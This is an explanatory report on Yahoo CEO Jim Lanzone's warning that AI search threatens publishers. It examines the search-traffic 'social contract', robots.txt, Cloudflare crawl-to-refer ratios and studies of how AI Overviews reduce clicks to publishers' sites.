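# Yahoo CEO Jim Lanzone's warning that AI search threatens publishers' survival

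## What Lanzone and Wang said, and what AI search is

On 21 October 2026 Jim Lanzone, the chief executive of the internet company Yahoo, told a media conference in New York that artificial intelligence was threatening the survival of publishers, meaning organisations that produce articles or other material for their own websites and earn money from advertising, subscriptions or both. He was referring to AI search, which answers a question with text generated from web pages instead of only listing links to them. A reader satisfied with the answer has little reason to open those pages, and publishers earn their money when people open them. Others had given the same warning for over a year, but it was unusual coming from Lanzone because Yahoo runs its own AI search product.

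### The remarks at the Paley summit

The Paley International Council Summit brings together executives from media, technology and finance. In August its organiser, the Paley Center for Media (2026), published an agenda listing Lanzone on a half-hour panel, "The New Economics of Attention", with Dennis Mathew, who runs the cable and broadband company Optimum, and Rose Wang, the chief operating officer of Bluesky. Bluesky is a decentralised social network, so users can in principle move their accounts to another operator. It had over 44 million users by June, according to We Are Resonate's *Bluesky’s Rose Wang Slams Facebook and X* (2026), which describes an earlier talk where Wang accused the big social networks of abandoning their original purpose.

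Katz (2026) reported the core of Lanzone's argument in *Yahoo CEO Warns AI Poses 'Existential' Threat to Publishers*, for the entertainment trade outlet TheWrap. Lanzone said that for the first "27, 28 years" of the internet, publishers and search engines had a "social contract" in which publishers let search engines copy their pages and search engines sent readers back. AI companies now use the same pages to generate answers without sending readers back, which Lanzone called an "existential issue" for publishers. His count of years is about right if it starts in 1995, when Yahoo was a young directory of websites, and ends around November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

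Lanzone also cited traffic falls of 60% to 70% and said, "You can't run a business that way," according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Yahoo CEO calls AI search an ‘existential issue’ for publishers*, a summary of TheWrap's report on the news site The Media Copilot. The site drafted the summary with AI, and human editors then revised it. Lanzone asked AI companies for stronger links to the sources of their answers. He did not say which publishers he meant or over what period, and his figure could describe a fall in search visits or in all visits. If a site gets half its visits from search, a 65% fall in search visits would reduce its total visits by about a third, compared with about two thirds if all its visits fell by 65%.

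Wang called today's internet "technofeudalism", the thesis that platform owners now live on rent from those who depend on them. She compared the dominant platforms to landowners who collect value from the creators and developers working on their land. She argued that users should control more of their identities and data, and that companies that favour an open internet should send traffic to one another. Asked about Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, she called them "monarchists".

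### One question, four kinds of answer

The dispute is about what happens between a person's question and a publisher's page. For example, someone wants to know when to plant garlic, and a gardening magazine has an article about it on its website.

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them for a search engine or an AI company. The search engine collects these copies long before anyone searches and keeps them in an index, which works roughly like the index of a book and lets it find pages on a topic in a fraction of a second. AI companies use crawlers to collect text for training their models or to fetch pages when a user asks a question.

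When the gardener types "when to plant garlic", an **ordinary results page** shows a list of links, each with a title and a snippet, which is a line or two of text from the page. Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, dismissed this format as an inefficient list of "ten blue links", the Columbia Journalism Review reported. The snippet may hint at the answer, but the gardener usually has to click. That click produces referral traffic, meaning visits that reach a website through a link on another service. The magazine can then show the gardener an advertisement, offer a newsletter or ask for a subscription.

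Calling search results a plain list of links is a simplification, because Google has mixed other things into them for about 20 years, as Lanzone told the technology site The Verge. His team at the search engine Ask.com built a forerunner of the boxes that Google later put among its links.

An **AI Overview** is Google's generated summary at the top of an ordinary results page. The gardener types the same words but first sees a few sentences of instructions: plant the cloves in autumn, some weeks before the ground freezes, pointed end up. The summary includes links to source pages, and the usual list of results is below it. GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026) described the Overviews as short summaries that appear on some searches, and quoted Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, as saying that people want a mix of AI and the web. Whether the gardener scrolls on to the magazine depends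 on how well the summary answered the question.

**AI Mode** is Google's conversational search, which makes the generated answer the main result. The gardener can ask a more complicated question, such as when to plant garlic in pots on a cold balcony and which variety to buy, and then ask a follow-up about watering. Links appear inside or beside the answer, with no long list underneath. PPC Land's *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5* (2026) reported in May that, by Google's count, AI Mode passed one billion monthly users within a year of its debut.

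Bloomberg's *Google Revamps Search for AI Era, Debuts Coding Tools* (2026) reported that in the same month Google rebuilt its search box for the longer queries that people bring to chatbots. PPC Land's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) explained that Google also let people ask a follow-up question inside an AI Overview and move directly into AI Mode. Studies that measured the two products separately before May 2026 therefore describe a sharper division than Google users now see.

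**Chatbots with web search**, such as ChatGPT and Claude, start from a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to generate more. The model can often answer the garlic question from training alone, in which case it opens no page and may show no link. For a question about this week's frost, the system runs a search, fetches a handful of current pages and gives them to the model to base its answer on, which engineers call grounding. The gardener sees the finished answer, usually with citations, but no results page. The magazine does get a visit in this case, but from a program that doesn't view advertisements or buy subscriptions.

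The term "AI search" covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and chatbots that search the web. In all of them, a publisher may have supplied the information. They differ mostly in how much work a reader must do to find the publisher, and how much reason the reader still has to visit its site.

### Yahoo's stake in the argument

Fortune's *Yahoo’s Jim Lanzone* (2025) described Yahoo as, among other things, an advertising business, a search engine, an email provider, a media company and an aggregator. The roles relevant to Lanzone's argument are publisher, aggregator of other publishers, and operator of an AI search product, and he stands to gain or lose something different in each.

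Yahoo publishes its own sports and finance coverage. Lanzone told advertisers in March that it was a top publisher whose content other answer engines take while sending little traffic back, according to AdExchanger's *Yahoo Says Its AI Isn’t Bad For Publishers* (2026). Yahoo's sites would get more visits if Google and OpenAI linked more generously, but Yahoo needs those visits less than most publishers do. In The Verge's *Yahoo CEO Jim Lanzone on reviving the web’s homepage*, an interview from March 2026, he said that over 70% of Yahoo's visits are direct, meaning that people don't follow a link from elsewhere to get there. Even if search supplied every other visit, and search traffic fell by 65%, Yahoo would lose only about a fifth of its visits. He also called the company very profitable. The threat to survival he describes therefore applies to other publishers rather than to Yahoo.

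Those other businesses include TechCrunch and Engadget, two technology sites that break news, which Yahoo has sold. Lanzone told The Verge that he wanted to stop competing with the likes of the Associated Press. His reason was a financial problem that would exist without AI search. A publisher that relies on cheap, automatically traded advertising cannot afford a premium newsroom, he said, and some publishers got into trouble by trying to run one.

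Yahoo gathers material from thousands of other publishers. Rather than simply buying the content, it sends them readers and in many cases shares revenue with them. If those publishers close, Yahoo has less to gather, so Lanzone has a reason to want them healthy. But publishers need Yahoo's readers more when Google sends them fewer, so the decline he deplores probably also strengthens Yahoo's position in negotiations with them. A strict rule that readers must end up on the original site would bind Yahoo too, since Lanzone says people read some of its partners' material on Yahoo's pages before they go any further.

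In January 2026, Yahoo launched Scout, an AI answer engine that uses Anthropic's Claude to write answers from Yahoo's data and from web pages that Microsoft's Bing finds. Lanzone's claim also serves as a sales pitch that other AI search takes from publishers while Scout links back to them. He told The Verge that he would be happy for rivals to copy the links. If they did, Yahoo would lose that selling point, but its own sites would get some visits. Scout still generates answers, though, and a good one can replace a visit to a publisher's site as easily as one from Google can.

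It is also unclear where Scout's links will lead. Liedtke (2026), in *Yahoo CEO Jim Lanzone on ‘the white whale of turnarounds’*, reported that Lanzone hopes Scout will keep sending traffic to Yahoo's other services, and AdExchanger asked whether Scout would favour Yahoo's own sites over other publishers. Lanzone told The Verge that Yahoo built Scout because it had to keep searches that were in danger of moving to chatbots. He added that after the trial period he planned to spread Scout across Yahoo's pages, much as Google has done with AI Mode. Axios' *Yahoo launches AI tools for NBA fans and investors* (2026) reported that by June he was speaking of "Scout as a service" for every Yahoo property, and that he said in the same conversation that Yahoo would not stay private forever. Yahoo may soon sell shares to the public, which gives it a reason to present its newest product favourably.

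Lanzone may still be right, but his word is poor evidence for the parts of the argument that suit Yahoo. Those parts need support from people with no commercial stake in them.

### How his position developed

Lanzone had used the phrase "social contract" before October. When Scout launched in January, he told Axios that its links were a deliberate attempt to "reestablish the social contract" (*Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout*, 2026). From the start, Yahoo also took part in a Microsoft pilot scheme meant to give publishers a lasting source of revenue.

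In March he told The Verge that a publisher lets a search engine crawl its site, and in return the search engine shows a snippet and sends traffic. He named Google's AI Mode as the biggest challenge to publishers but was fairly gentle about Google's motives. He said ChatGPT got to market first, with an interface that AI researchers had designed to look like a university paper with citations, and Google copied it for fear of losing users. He thought Google would have built something closer to Scout if it had gone first. He also condemned AI companies for training their original models on content they took without asking. That complaint is separate from the one about lost readers, since a company could remedy either without the other.

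In the same interview, he said Yahoo would not have the content for great answers "if publishers aren't healthy", which gives AI companies a selfish reason to heed the warning. Later that month he went further, telling the advertisers that AI answer engines cannot exist unless publishers survive.

By June, Lanzone was criticizing the AI industry as a whole rather than one Google product. At Cannes Lions, the advertising festival, he argued that AI companies had got the social contract wrong and that licensing payments would never grow large enough to sustain the internet, according to *What AI can't replace* (Heath, 2026). He said only so many publishers can sell subscriptions, which left prominent links as his remedy. Yet he also told Heath that real journalism would always have a market and that Yahoo, as an aggregator, was "pretty bullish". That is hard to reconcile with his warning of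 an existential crisis four months later, unless he meant that journalism will survive without many of the companies that now produce it.

The word "existential" and the figure of 60% to 70% were new in October. Three weeks after the summit, Yahoo became the first company to take a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content used in AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Yahoo now both links to publishers and pays them, although Lanzone had doubted in June that payment could ever be enough.

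The word had already been in use for some time. In June 2025, the headline of Axios' *Publishers facing existential threat from AI, Cloudflare CEO says* (2025) attributed the warning to Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that helps websites manage and block automated visitors. A month later Danielle Coffey, who leads the News/Media Alliance, an association of more than 2,000 outlets, used almost the same words about Google in Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). Both have an interest in the issue, since Prince sells protection against crawlers and Coffey speaks for publishers.

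A September 2026 court filing by The New York Times Company and other news publishers revealed that AI executives also worry about the threat to publishers, according to The Information's *AI Executives Fret About Existential Threat AI Poses—to Publishers*. Abu-Fadel names one of them as Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The publishers' lawyers naturally picked passages that helped their case, but an executive has no commercial reason to exaggerate the harm his own product does, so Turley's remark is stronger evidence than Lanzone's.

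### The argument, step by step

Lanzone never set out his case as a formal argument, but the pieces from January to October fit together like this:

1. Publishers and search engines had an exchange: publishers let search engines copy their pages, and search engines sent them readers.
2. AI answers break that exchange, because they use the pages and send back far fewer readers.
3. A large enough loss of readers can put a publisher out of business.
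4. AI search needs publishers, because its answers depend on what publishers produce.
5. So AI companies should send readers back.

Two separate reasons support the conclusion. The first is fairness, because AI companies kept the benefit of an old bargain but stopped doing their part. The second is self-interest, because a company that ruins its suppliers will eventually have nothing to serve. Someone could accept the first reason and still think AI search would do fine without most publishers.

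The appeal to self-interest is also flawed. An AI company that sends readers to publishers bears the loss alone, while all its competitors benefit from healthier publishers, so each company has an incentive to wait for the others to go first. Neither reason shows that publishers must get readers in particular, since money might be enough. To rule that out, Lanzone needs his further claim that payments will never reach far enough.

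## The exchange of content for traffic that Lanzone calls a social contract

Publishers have long let search engines copy their pages in return for readers. Lanzone's argument starts from this exchange because AI companies can only have broken a bargain if one existed.

### What each side gave and received

The publisher let search engines copy its work and paid the small cost of serving pages to their crawlers. In Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025), Matthew Prince summed up Google's offer as "let us copy your content for search, and we'll send you traffic". Prince included advertising, subscriptions and the pleasure of being read among the publisher's rewards, and that pleasure was all many hobbyists wanted from their websites. Lee and Payne, in *Unmasking the crawls with Attribution Business Insights*, also written for Cloudflare, add affiliate revenue, the commission a site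 earns when a reader follows its link to a shop and buys something.

The search engine got an index without paying for the pages in it, and sold advertisements beside the results. Google also found ways to earn money after readers clicked through to other sites. It bought the advertising company DoubleClick and built AdSense, which places advertisements on other people's sites and gives Google a share of the proceeds. It also bought Urchin, whose software became Google Analytics, so that publishers could count their visitors. The money Google made on other sites probably did more than goodwill to keep the exchange going for so long.

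Search results also used to show very little of a page, so the gardening magazine could let Google copy its whole article on garlic and still expect readers to visit.

### Robots.txt

Nobody signed anything. The nearest thing to written terms is robots.txt, a plain text file that a publisher places at the top level of its site with instructions for crawlers. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, dates the practice to 1994. The gardening magazine's file might contain these lines:

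```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /garlic/
```

`User-agent` names the crawler the rules apply to, here the one OpenAI uses to collect training text. `Disallow: /` closes the whole site to that crawler, because every page's path begins with a slash. `Allow: /garlic/` makes an exception for pages in the garlic folder.

A well-behaved crawler downloads this file first and looks for its own name. If it doesn't find one, it follows the rules marked with an asterisk, which cover all other crawlers. If there are none, it treats the whole site as open. Before fetching a page, it checks the page's path against the rules, and if two rules conflict, it follows the longer, more specific one. GPTBot would therefore skip the magazine's article on roses and copy the one on garlic.

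Under these rules, site owners who don't object are treated as having given permission. A search engine could index millions of sites without asking their owners, and even owners who had never heard of robots.txt took part in the exchange.

A publisher can use the file, which is the only written part of the exchange, to say which crawlers may copy which pages, but not to set a price or ask for readers in return. In evidence to a House of Lords committee in January 2026, RSL Collective's *The RSL 1.0 Standard* described this as a binary choice between allowing access and blocking it. The group promotes a rival product, a format for machine-readable licence terms that Yahoo helped develop, but it is right about the limitation.

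Robots.txt is also only a request. The magazine's server sends its pages to any program that asks for them, whether or not the program has read the file. To keep a crawler out, the publisher has to recognise it and make the server refuse it, which is difficult if the crawler disguises itself as an ordinary browser. (Whether ignoring the file breaks the law is a separate question, which courts have had to consider.)

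Many AI companies' programs ignore robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, found that 30% of AI bots' page fetches in the last quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt, Digiday reported. For ChatGPT-User, the program that opens pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, the figure was 42%. TollBit profits from publishers' alarm about this, and one could argue that a program fetching a single page at a person's request is more like a browser than a crawler. Even so, publishers can't count on AI companies to respect a refusal.

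### How well the word "contract" fits

Lanzone called the exchange a "social contract", a term political philosophers use for an agreement that people never signed but that their conduct implies. His claim can therefore hold without a signed agreement if the search engines' conduct implied a promise to keep sending readers to publishers.

There is a decent case that the exchange was a social contract. Publishers and search engines both gained from it and kept it up for more than 25 years, long enough for publishers to build businesses on it. Publishers hired people to make their pages easier for search engines to find, and Google encouraged this by giving them tools to measure the results. Belson and Rhea write in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* that a traditional search crawler would scan a site's content at most a couple of times for each visitor it sent. A publisher that expected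 no visitors would have had much less reason to leave its site open to crawlers.

Many site owners evidently still accept this exchange and allow copying when it might bring them readers. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), from a company that sells search-optimisation tools, includes Cloudflare's scan of 4,367 robots.txt files from leading websites. GPTBot collects training text and sends no readers back; 639 files barred it from at least part of the site, and 363 explicitly allowed it. OpenAI's search crawler feeds answers that can carry links; 292 files barred it and 332 allowed it.

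Search engines never promised publishers a particular number of readers, so the number could fall without anyone breaking a promise. According to PPC Land, Prince told CNBC in May 2025 that a decade earlier Google had crawled two pages for every visitor it sent, and that this had risen to six by late 2024 and 15 by that spring. If those figures are right, the exchange had become three times worse for publishers by late 2024, when AI Overviews were only a few months old in the United States and AI Mode did not exist.

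Google also set nearly all the terms. It decided how to rank pages, how much of each page to show and what to put around the links. Publishers could only accept these terms or leave, and leaving was hardly realistic for most of them. According to SEOmator, Google still supplied 91% of the referral traffic that Cloudflare tracked in October 2026.

The fights over news excerpts in the 2010s showed how uneven the relationship between publishers and Google was. Germany gave press publishers a right to charge for excerpts in 2013, and the following year Axel Springer, one of the country's largest publishers, stopped Google from showing excerpts from several of its sites. Its traffic from Google dropped so sharply that it allowed the excerpts again after about two weeks. When Spain passed a law in 2014 that required news aggregators to pay for excerpts, Google closed its news service there and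 kept it closed for over seven years. Axel Springer's retreat supports Lanzone's claim that excerpts brought readers. But these disputes took place in the middle of the period when he says the social contract held, and some large publishers already thought they were getting a bad deal.

Search engines were also answering questions themselves long before generative AI. In 2012, Google introduced knowledge panels, boxes beside the results with facts about a person, place or thing. It later added featured snippets, which display a passage from a web page above the links. Someone who searched for when to plant garlic might see "in autumn, before the ground freezes", copied from the gardening magazine, and never visit the magazine's site. A search that ends without a click on any result is called a zero-click search.

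Prince wrote that after Google added an answer box, 75% of mobile searches ended without the user leaving Google, and that AI Overviews then pushed the share higher. The 75% figure is weak because Prince took it from a marketing agency's blog, and it covers only phones, where people often want a quick fact. It also includes searches where the user gave up or typed a better query, so not every one lost a publisher a visit. Even if the true share was much lower, a great many searches sent nobody to a publisher before AI Overviews existed.

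"Custom" seems a better word than "contract". Publishers had good reason to expect readers, but nobody had promised them any, and Google had been keeping more of those readers for itself for years. That weakens the claim that AI companies broke an agreement about traffic.

Lanzone would have a stronger case if he objected to how companies use the copies. Publishers opened their sites so that search engines could help people find their pages, and Google now also uses those pages to write answers that people can read instead. Publishers can object to that new use even if Google never owed them any traffic. The objection is hard to act on because Google uses the same crawler for its search results and its AI answers.

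The complaint applies differently to OpenAI and Anthropic, which didn't run search engines during the years Lanzone describes and so had no earlier bargain to break. They started copying pages that were open by default, an arrangement publishers had accepted for the sake of search, and at first their products sent almost no readers back to publishers' sites.

### Pages crawled and visitors sent

Cloudflare tries to measure the change with its crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor the company's services send back. Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, so it can observe both crawls and referrals on a large scale. A high ratio also helps Cloudflare sell its tools against crawlers.

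Belson and Rhea published the method in July 2025. Cloudflare counts the web pages it serves to all of a company's crawlers, leaving out images and other files. It then counts page requests from visitors who clicked through from one of that company's sites, as reported by their browsers in the Referer header (the misspelling is part of the standard). The ratio is the first count divided by the second.

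If Anthropic's crawlers fetched 9,680 pages from the gardening magazine in October, and 20 readers arrived with a header naming claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot, the ratio would be 9,680 divided by 20, or 484:1. That was Anthropic's actual ratio across Cloudflare's network that month. At Google's ratio, crawlers would have fetched only 76 pages for the same 20 readers.

SEOmator collected the monthly ratios for 2026. The October figures cover the first 30 days of the month, and the last column shows the inverse of each ratio.

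| Company | January 2026 | October 2026 | Visitors per 10,000 pages crawled, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.7:1 | 3.8:1 | about 2,600 |
| Anthropic | 47,778:1 | 484:1 | about 21 |
| OpenAI | 1,308:1 | 782:1 | about 13 |
| Perplexity | 111:1 | 4,049:1 | 2 or 3 |
| Mistral | 22:1 | no visitors counted | 0 |

In October, Microsoft's ratio was 39:1, and that of DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, was 3.0:1. Traditional search still sends publishers far more readers per page copied than chatbots and AI answer engines do.

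The AI companies' ratios have changed sharply, though. According to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025), Anthropic's fell from almost 287,000:1 in January 2025 to about 38,000:1 in July, after Claude gained web search with links to its sources. It fell by a further factor of about 99 between January and October 2026. In the later months of that decline, Claude's share of referrals rose while Anthropic's main crawler accounted for a smaller share of all crawling. The ratio rose for Perplexity, an AI answer engine that cites its sources, because its crawling grew much faster than the number of visitors it sent.

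Writers keep citing old figures long after the ratios have changed. In December 2026, *AIエージェントがウェブの「主役」になる時代 Cloudflareが描く、コンテンツに対価が回る新しいインターネット* (Tsuchimoto, 2026) gave Anthropic's ratio as 42,000:1, nearly 90 times the October figure. That number almost certainly describes an earlier period, since Anthropic's ratio had fallen below 2,000:1 by July. Search Engine Journal found seven different ratios for Anthropic, ranging from 2,237:1 to 70,900:1, all published within about 13 months and all attributed to Cloudflare.

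### What the ratio leaves out

The count of visitors is too low by an unknown amount. Belson and Rhea acknowledged that clicks from Claude's app carry no Referer header, and they believed the same was true of other companies' apps. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Anthropic said it could not confirm Cloudflare's figures and that its new search feature was sending rapidly growing traffic to websites.

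OpenAI's figure for October 2026 shows how badly this can distort the ratio. ChatGPT adds a tag to the web addresses it links to, so SEOmator could count visits from ChatGPT to its own site even when the header was missing. The share of visits with a header fell from about half to almost none within two weeks, yet visits rose 48% from September to October. Over the same weeks, OpenAI's ratio on Cloudflare's network jumped from 361:1 to 1,995:1. SEOmator's data covers only one site, but the timing suggests that most of the jump came from missing headers rather than a drop in readers.

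The page count is also flawed because Cloudflare lumps all of a company's crawlers together. A crawler that gathers training text can't send visitors to a site, unlike one that fetches pages for search answers. Training accounted for about 44% of AI bots' requests in October, so a company that trains a large model can have a very poor ratio even if its search product includes many links. The number of fetches also doesn't show how much a company used a page. It might copy an article once and use it for thousands of answers, or copy it a hundred times and never use it.

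These flaws don't account for the whole gap between chatbots and traditional search. Even if nine out of ten of Claude's visitors arrived without a header, Anthropic's true ratio would be about 48:1, more than 12 times Google's. At least for chatbots, that supports Lanzone's claim that AI companies take pages and send back far fewer readers.

This evidence gives much weaker support to his claim that publishers have lost most of their search traffic. Claude and ChatGPT together supplied under 1% of the referrals Cloudflare tracked in October. They may still reduce visits to publishers if people ask a chatbot what they would once have typed into Google, but the ratio doesn't measure those lost visits. A large fall in search visits would have to appear mainly in Google's referrals, and Google's ratio hardly changed during 2026. Prince's figure of 15:1 came from a spike in the spring of 2025.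 By October 2026 Google's ratio was back at 3.8:1, less than twice the 2:1 he gave for a decade earlier.

A steady ratio can hide a large loss for publishers. If Google crawled half as many pages and sent half as many readers, its ratio would stay the same while publishers lost half their visits from Google. SearchPilot notes that website owners' analytics show clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode as ordinary Google clicks, so publishers can't separate them out either.

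## How an AI answer takes the place of a visit

Cloudflare can count the readers who arrive at a publisher's site, but not those who read an AI answer and don't click through. To study those readers, researchers have recorded what people do after individual searches, and in one experiment they removed the AI answers to see what changed.

### From question to answer

When the gardener asks AI Mode about garlic in pots on a cold balcony, the system first splits the question into several searches that the gardener doesn't see. Google calls this step "query fan-out". One search might cover planting dates, another how well garlic survives frost in a pot, and a third the hardiest varieties.

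Each search returns candidate pages, and the system picks the passages that fit best. It might take two sentences about planting depth from the gardening magazine's 1,500-word article. The photographs, advertisements and subscription box stay on the magazine's site. A language model then writes a single answer from the chosen passages, often combining material from several publishers in one paragraph, and the system adds links to the source pages.

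For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 Overviews in March and April 2026 and found a median of eight cited pages in each. Nearly 30% of the cited sites were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same search, so ranking high and being cited are only partly related. The researchers also broke the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the cited pages. The pages didn't mention 7% of the claims, and they contradicted or disagreed about another 4%. Readers therefore have some reason to check the sources.

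The gardener can't click a link until the answer is on the screen, and by then may already know to plant in October. The gardener would then need another reason to click, such as doubt, curiosity or a wish for more detail.

Google wrote an Overview for 13.7% of the 55,393 trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran. The rate was low partly because half of the searches were about sport, where Overviews are uncommon. It was 65% for searches phrased as questions and 84% for those beginning with "how". By subject, it ranged from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46% for hobbies and leisure. Politics was near the bottom at 7.5%, so a gardening magazine is much more exposed to Overviews than a political newsletter is.

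### Answers that replace a visit and answers that prompt one

An AI answer substitutes for a visit when it meets the need that would have led to one. It can also introduce a reader to a page they would never have found. Click counts alone can't distinguish the two, because both depend on what the reader would have done without the answer. A zero-click search takes no visit from publishers if the person was never going to click, and a click on a citation adds none if the person would have clicked the same page in the search results below.

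AI is probably to blame for little of the traffic that sports sites lose on match scores, even though scores look like the clearest case of an answer replacing a visit. A reader who only wants the score has no reason to visit a sports site once it is on the screen. *What 13 Billion Google Searches Reveal About Zero-Click Behavior* (Dombrowski, 2026), a study for the marketing firm iPullRank, found that searches about live sport ended without a click more often than any other kind, because Google displays the score in its own sports box. Sports sites were losing those visits before Google had AI Overviews.

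The effect of AI answers on visits is harder to judge for a long investigation. Say a newspaper spends a year finding out why a hospital's death rate rose. Someone who asks an AI about those deaths gets the finding in three sentences, and many people who would have opened the article wanted only the finding. But someone who asks whether the hospital is a good place for an operation may learn that the investigation exists and read all of it. The main click studies don't separate investigative journalism from other content, so we can only guess which group is larger.

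Whether an AI answer replaces a visit to a product review depends on what the reader wants from the review. If a magazine tests ten garlic presses and an AI answer names the winner, the reader can go straight to a shop, and the magazine loses its commission. A reader who wants to know how a press holds up after a year of use will get less from a summary. Dombrowski measured how often searches that normally lead people to a given site ended on Google's page instead. The figure was 33% for the film database IMDb and 31% for Wikipedia, but 14% for the discussion site Reddit, where people go for other people's opinions. These figures cover everything Google puts on the page, including its older fact boxes, so they don't isolate the effect of AI.

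The best evidence that AI answers can prompt visits also comes from Reddit. Google includes Reddit's adult communities in its ordinary results but bars Overviews from citing them, which gives researchers a comparison group. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tracked 70,683 general communities and 34,329 adult ones before and after Overviews reached six more countries in August 2024. Daily comments in the general communities rose by 12% relative to the adult ones. The gain in communities built around facts, where the researchers place news, was less than half the gain in those built around opinions and experiences.

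That result doesn't show that AI search helps publishers. The researchers counted comments, which most visitors to a website never leave. Part of the 12% also comes from a decline in the adult communities, and that decline may have had other causes. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, suggest that Reddit is a special case because Overviews cite it unusually often, following its data-sharing agreement with Google. The extra gain in comments for experience-based communities disappeared after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues think that people who can ask follow-up questions have less need to read the discussion themselves.

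### What people do after a search

The best-known figures on clicks come from the Pew Research Center, which recorded the browsing of 900 consenting American adults in March 2025. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) collected the results pages for the participants' searches in April, found that about 18% had an Overview, and checked what each person had done next.

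People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% on pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on only about 1% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of pages without one.

A drop from 15% to 8% is 47%, but this doesn't show that Overviews cut clicks nearly in half, because the two groups contain different kinds of searches. Someone who types "how deep to plant garlic" will probably get an Overview, while someone who types the name of a seed merchant probably won't, and is very likely to click because they want that merchant's site. If how-to questions would have drawn fewer clicks even without Overviews, Pew's gap overstates the effect of the Overviews. It could also understate the effect, if people who type out a full question are usually more willing to read a page.

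Chapekis and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. But those measures only roughly capture what someone wanted to know, and the researchers make no claim about cause. They also collected the results pages up to six weeks after the searches, so some people may not have seen the Overview that the researchers later found. Such errors would tend to make the gap look smaller than it was.

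An experiment can avoid these problems by changing whether people see an Overview without changing their questions. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, paid 1,065 Americans to install a Chrome extension and observed them for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 randomly chosen participants, the extension deleted every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

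| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search, where Google produced an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, where Google produced no Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The Overviews therefore removed about 38% of clicks on the searches where they appeared. Agarwal and Sen later revised the figure to 39.8%. The two groups behaved almost alike on searches without an Overview, where the extension had nothing to delete. This is good evidence that the extension didn't affect their clicking in any other way.

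The experiment also provides a check on Pew's method. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an Overview drew 40% fewer clicks than searches without one. Pew made the same kind of comparison, and here the result is very close to the effect the experiment measured. Pew's own gap also shrinks to about 40% if the 1% of visits with a click inside the Overview are added to the 8%, to match how the experiment counts clicks. So the mix of questions probably distorts Pew's result less than one might fear, though it may have mattered more in March 2025, when Google showed Overviews on fewer searches.

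Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. There, they cut clicks on the first ordinary result from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. Overviews further down made no measurable difference. People may be reading the Overview instead of visiting the publisher's site, or, more simply, they may click whatever comes first, and the Overview has pushed publishers down. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations because Google doesn't choose the position at random.

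The experiment gives little support to Google's claims that Overviews send people to helpful pages and that the clicks publishers still get are better ones. Links inside the Overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen, and people who clicked through with Overviews present stayed no longer on the sites they reached. People with Overviews didn't rate Google any higher or search more often, so there were no extra searches to make up for fewer clicks per search. Publishers lost visits, while clicks on Google's advertisements stayed about the same.

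The remaining 295 participants had all their searches redirected to AI Mode. Across all searches in each group, they averaged 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual and 0.64 for people with Overviews hidden. This comparison is much weaker, because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or got around the redirection. Those who stayed may have been unusually content with AI answers, and so less inclined to click.

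### Before-and-after comparisons

The experiment covered paid volunteers on desktop computers for two weeks. To study millions of ordinary readers, researchers have compared traffic before and after Google introduced Overviews in the United States in May 2024. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) shows that news publishers' search visits held roughly steady until that month and then fell. But Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024, so a before-and-after comparison isn't enough to isolate the effect of Overviews.

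Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan dealt with this by comparing different language versions of the same Wikipedia articles. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French versions live in countries where Google didn't show Overviews by default until 2025. From May to December 2024, search visits to about half a million English articles fell by 5.5% relative to the German versions and 4.8% relative to the French. The researchers estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

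Those figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both cite the study as finding a fall of about 15%, which is three times the October figure and no longer the study's main finding.

Wikipedia's 5% fall is compatible with the experiment's 38%, because the 38% applies only to searches with an Overview. The 5% is an average across everyone who reached English articles from a search engine, including people in countries without Overviews and people whose search didn't trigger one. If American readers accounted for the entire loss, their search visits fell by about 13%.

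The Wikipedia result is also somewhat fragile. It relies on the assumption that English traffic would otherwise have moved in step with German and French traffic, but the series had already drifted apart slightly before May 2024. The finding holds if later drift was as much as 35% to 40% of the largest earlier change, but may not hold if it was larger. A comparison with Japanese articles gives a fall of 16.5%, though it covers a shorter period and a less similar audience. The direction of the effect seems reasonably secure, but its size is much less certain.

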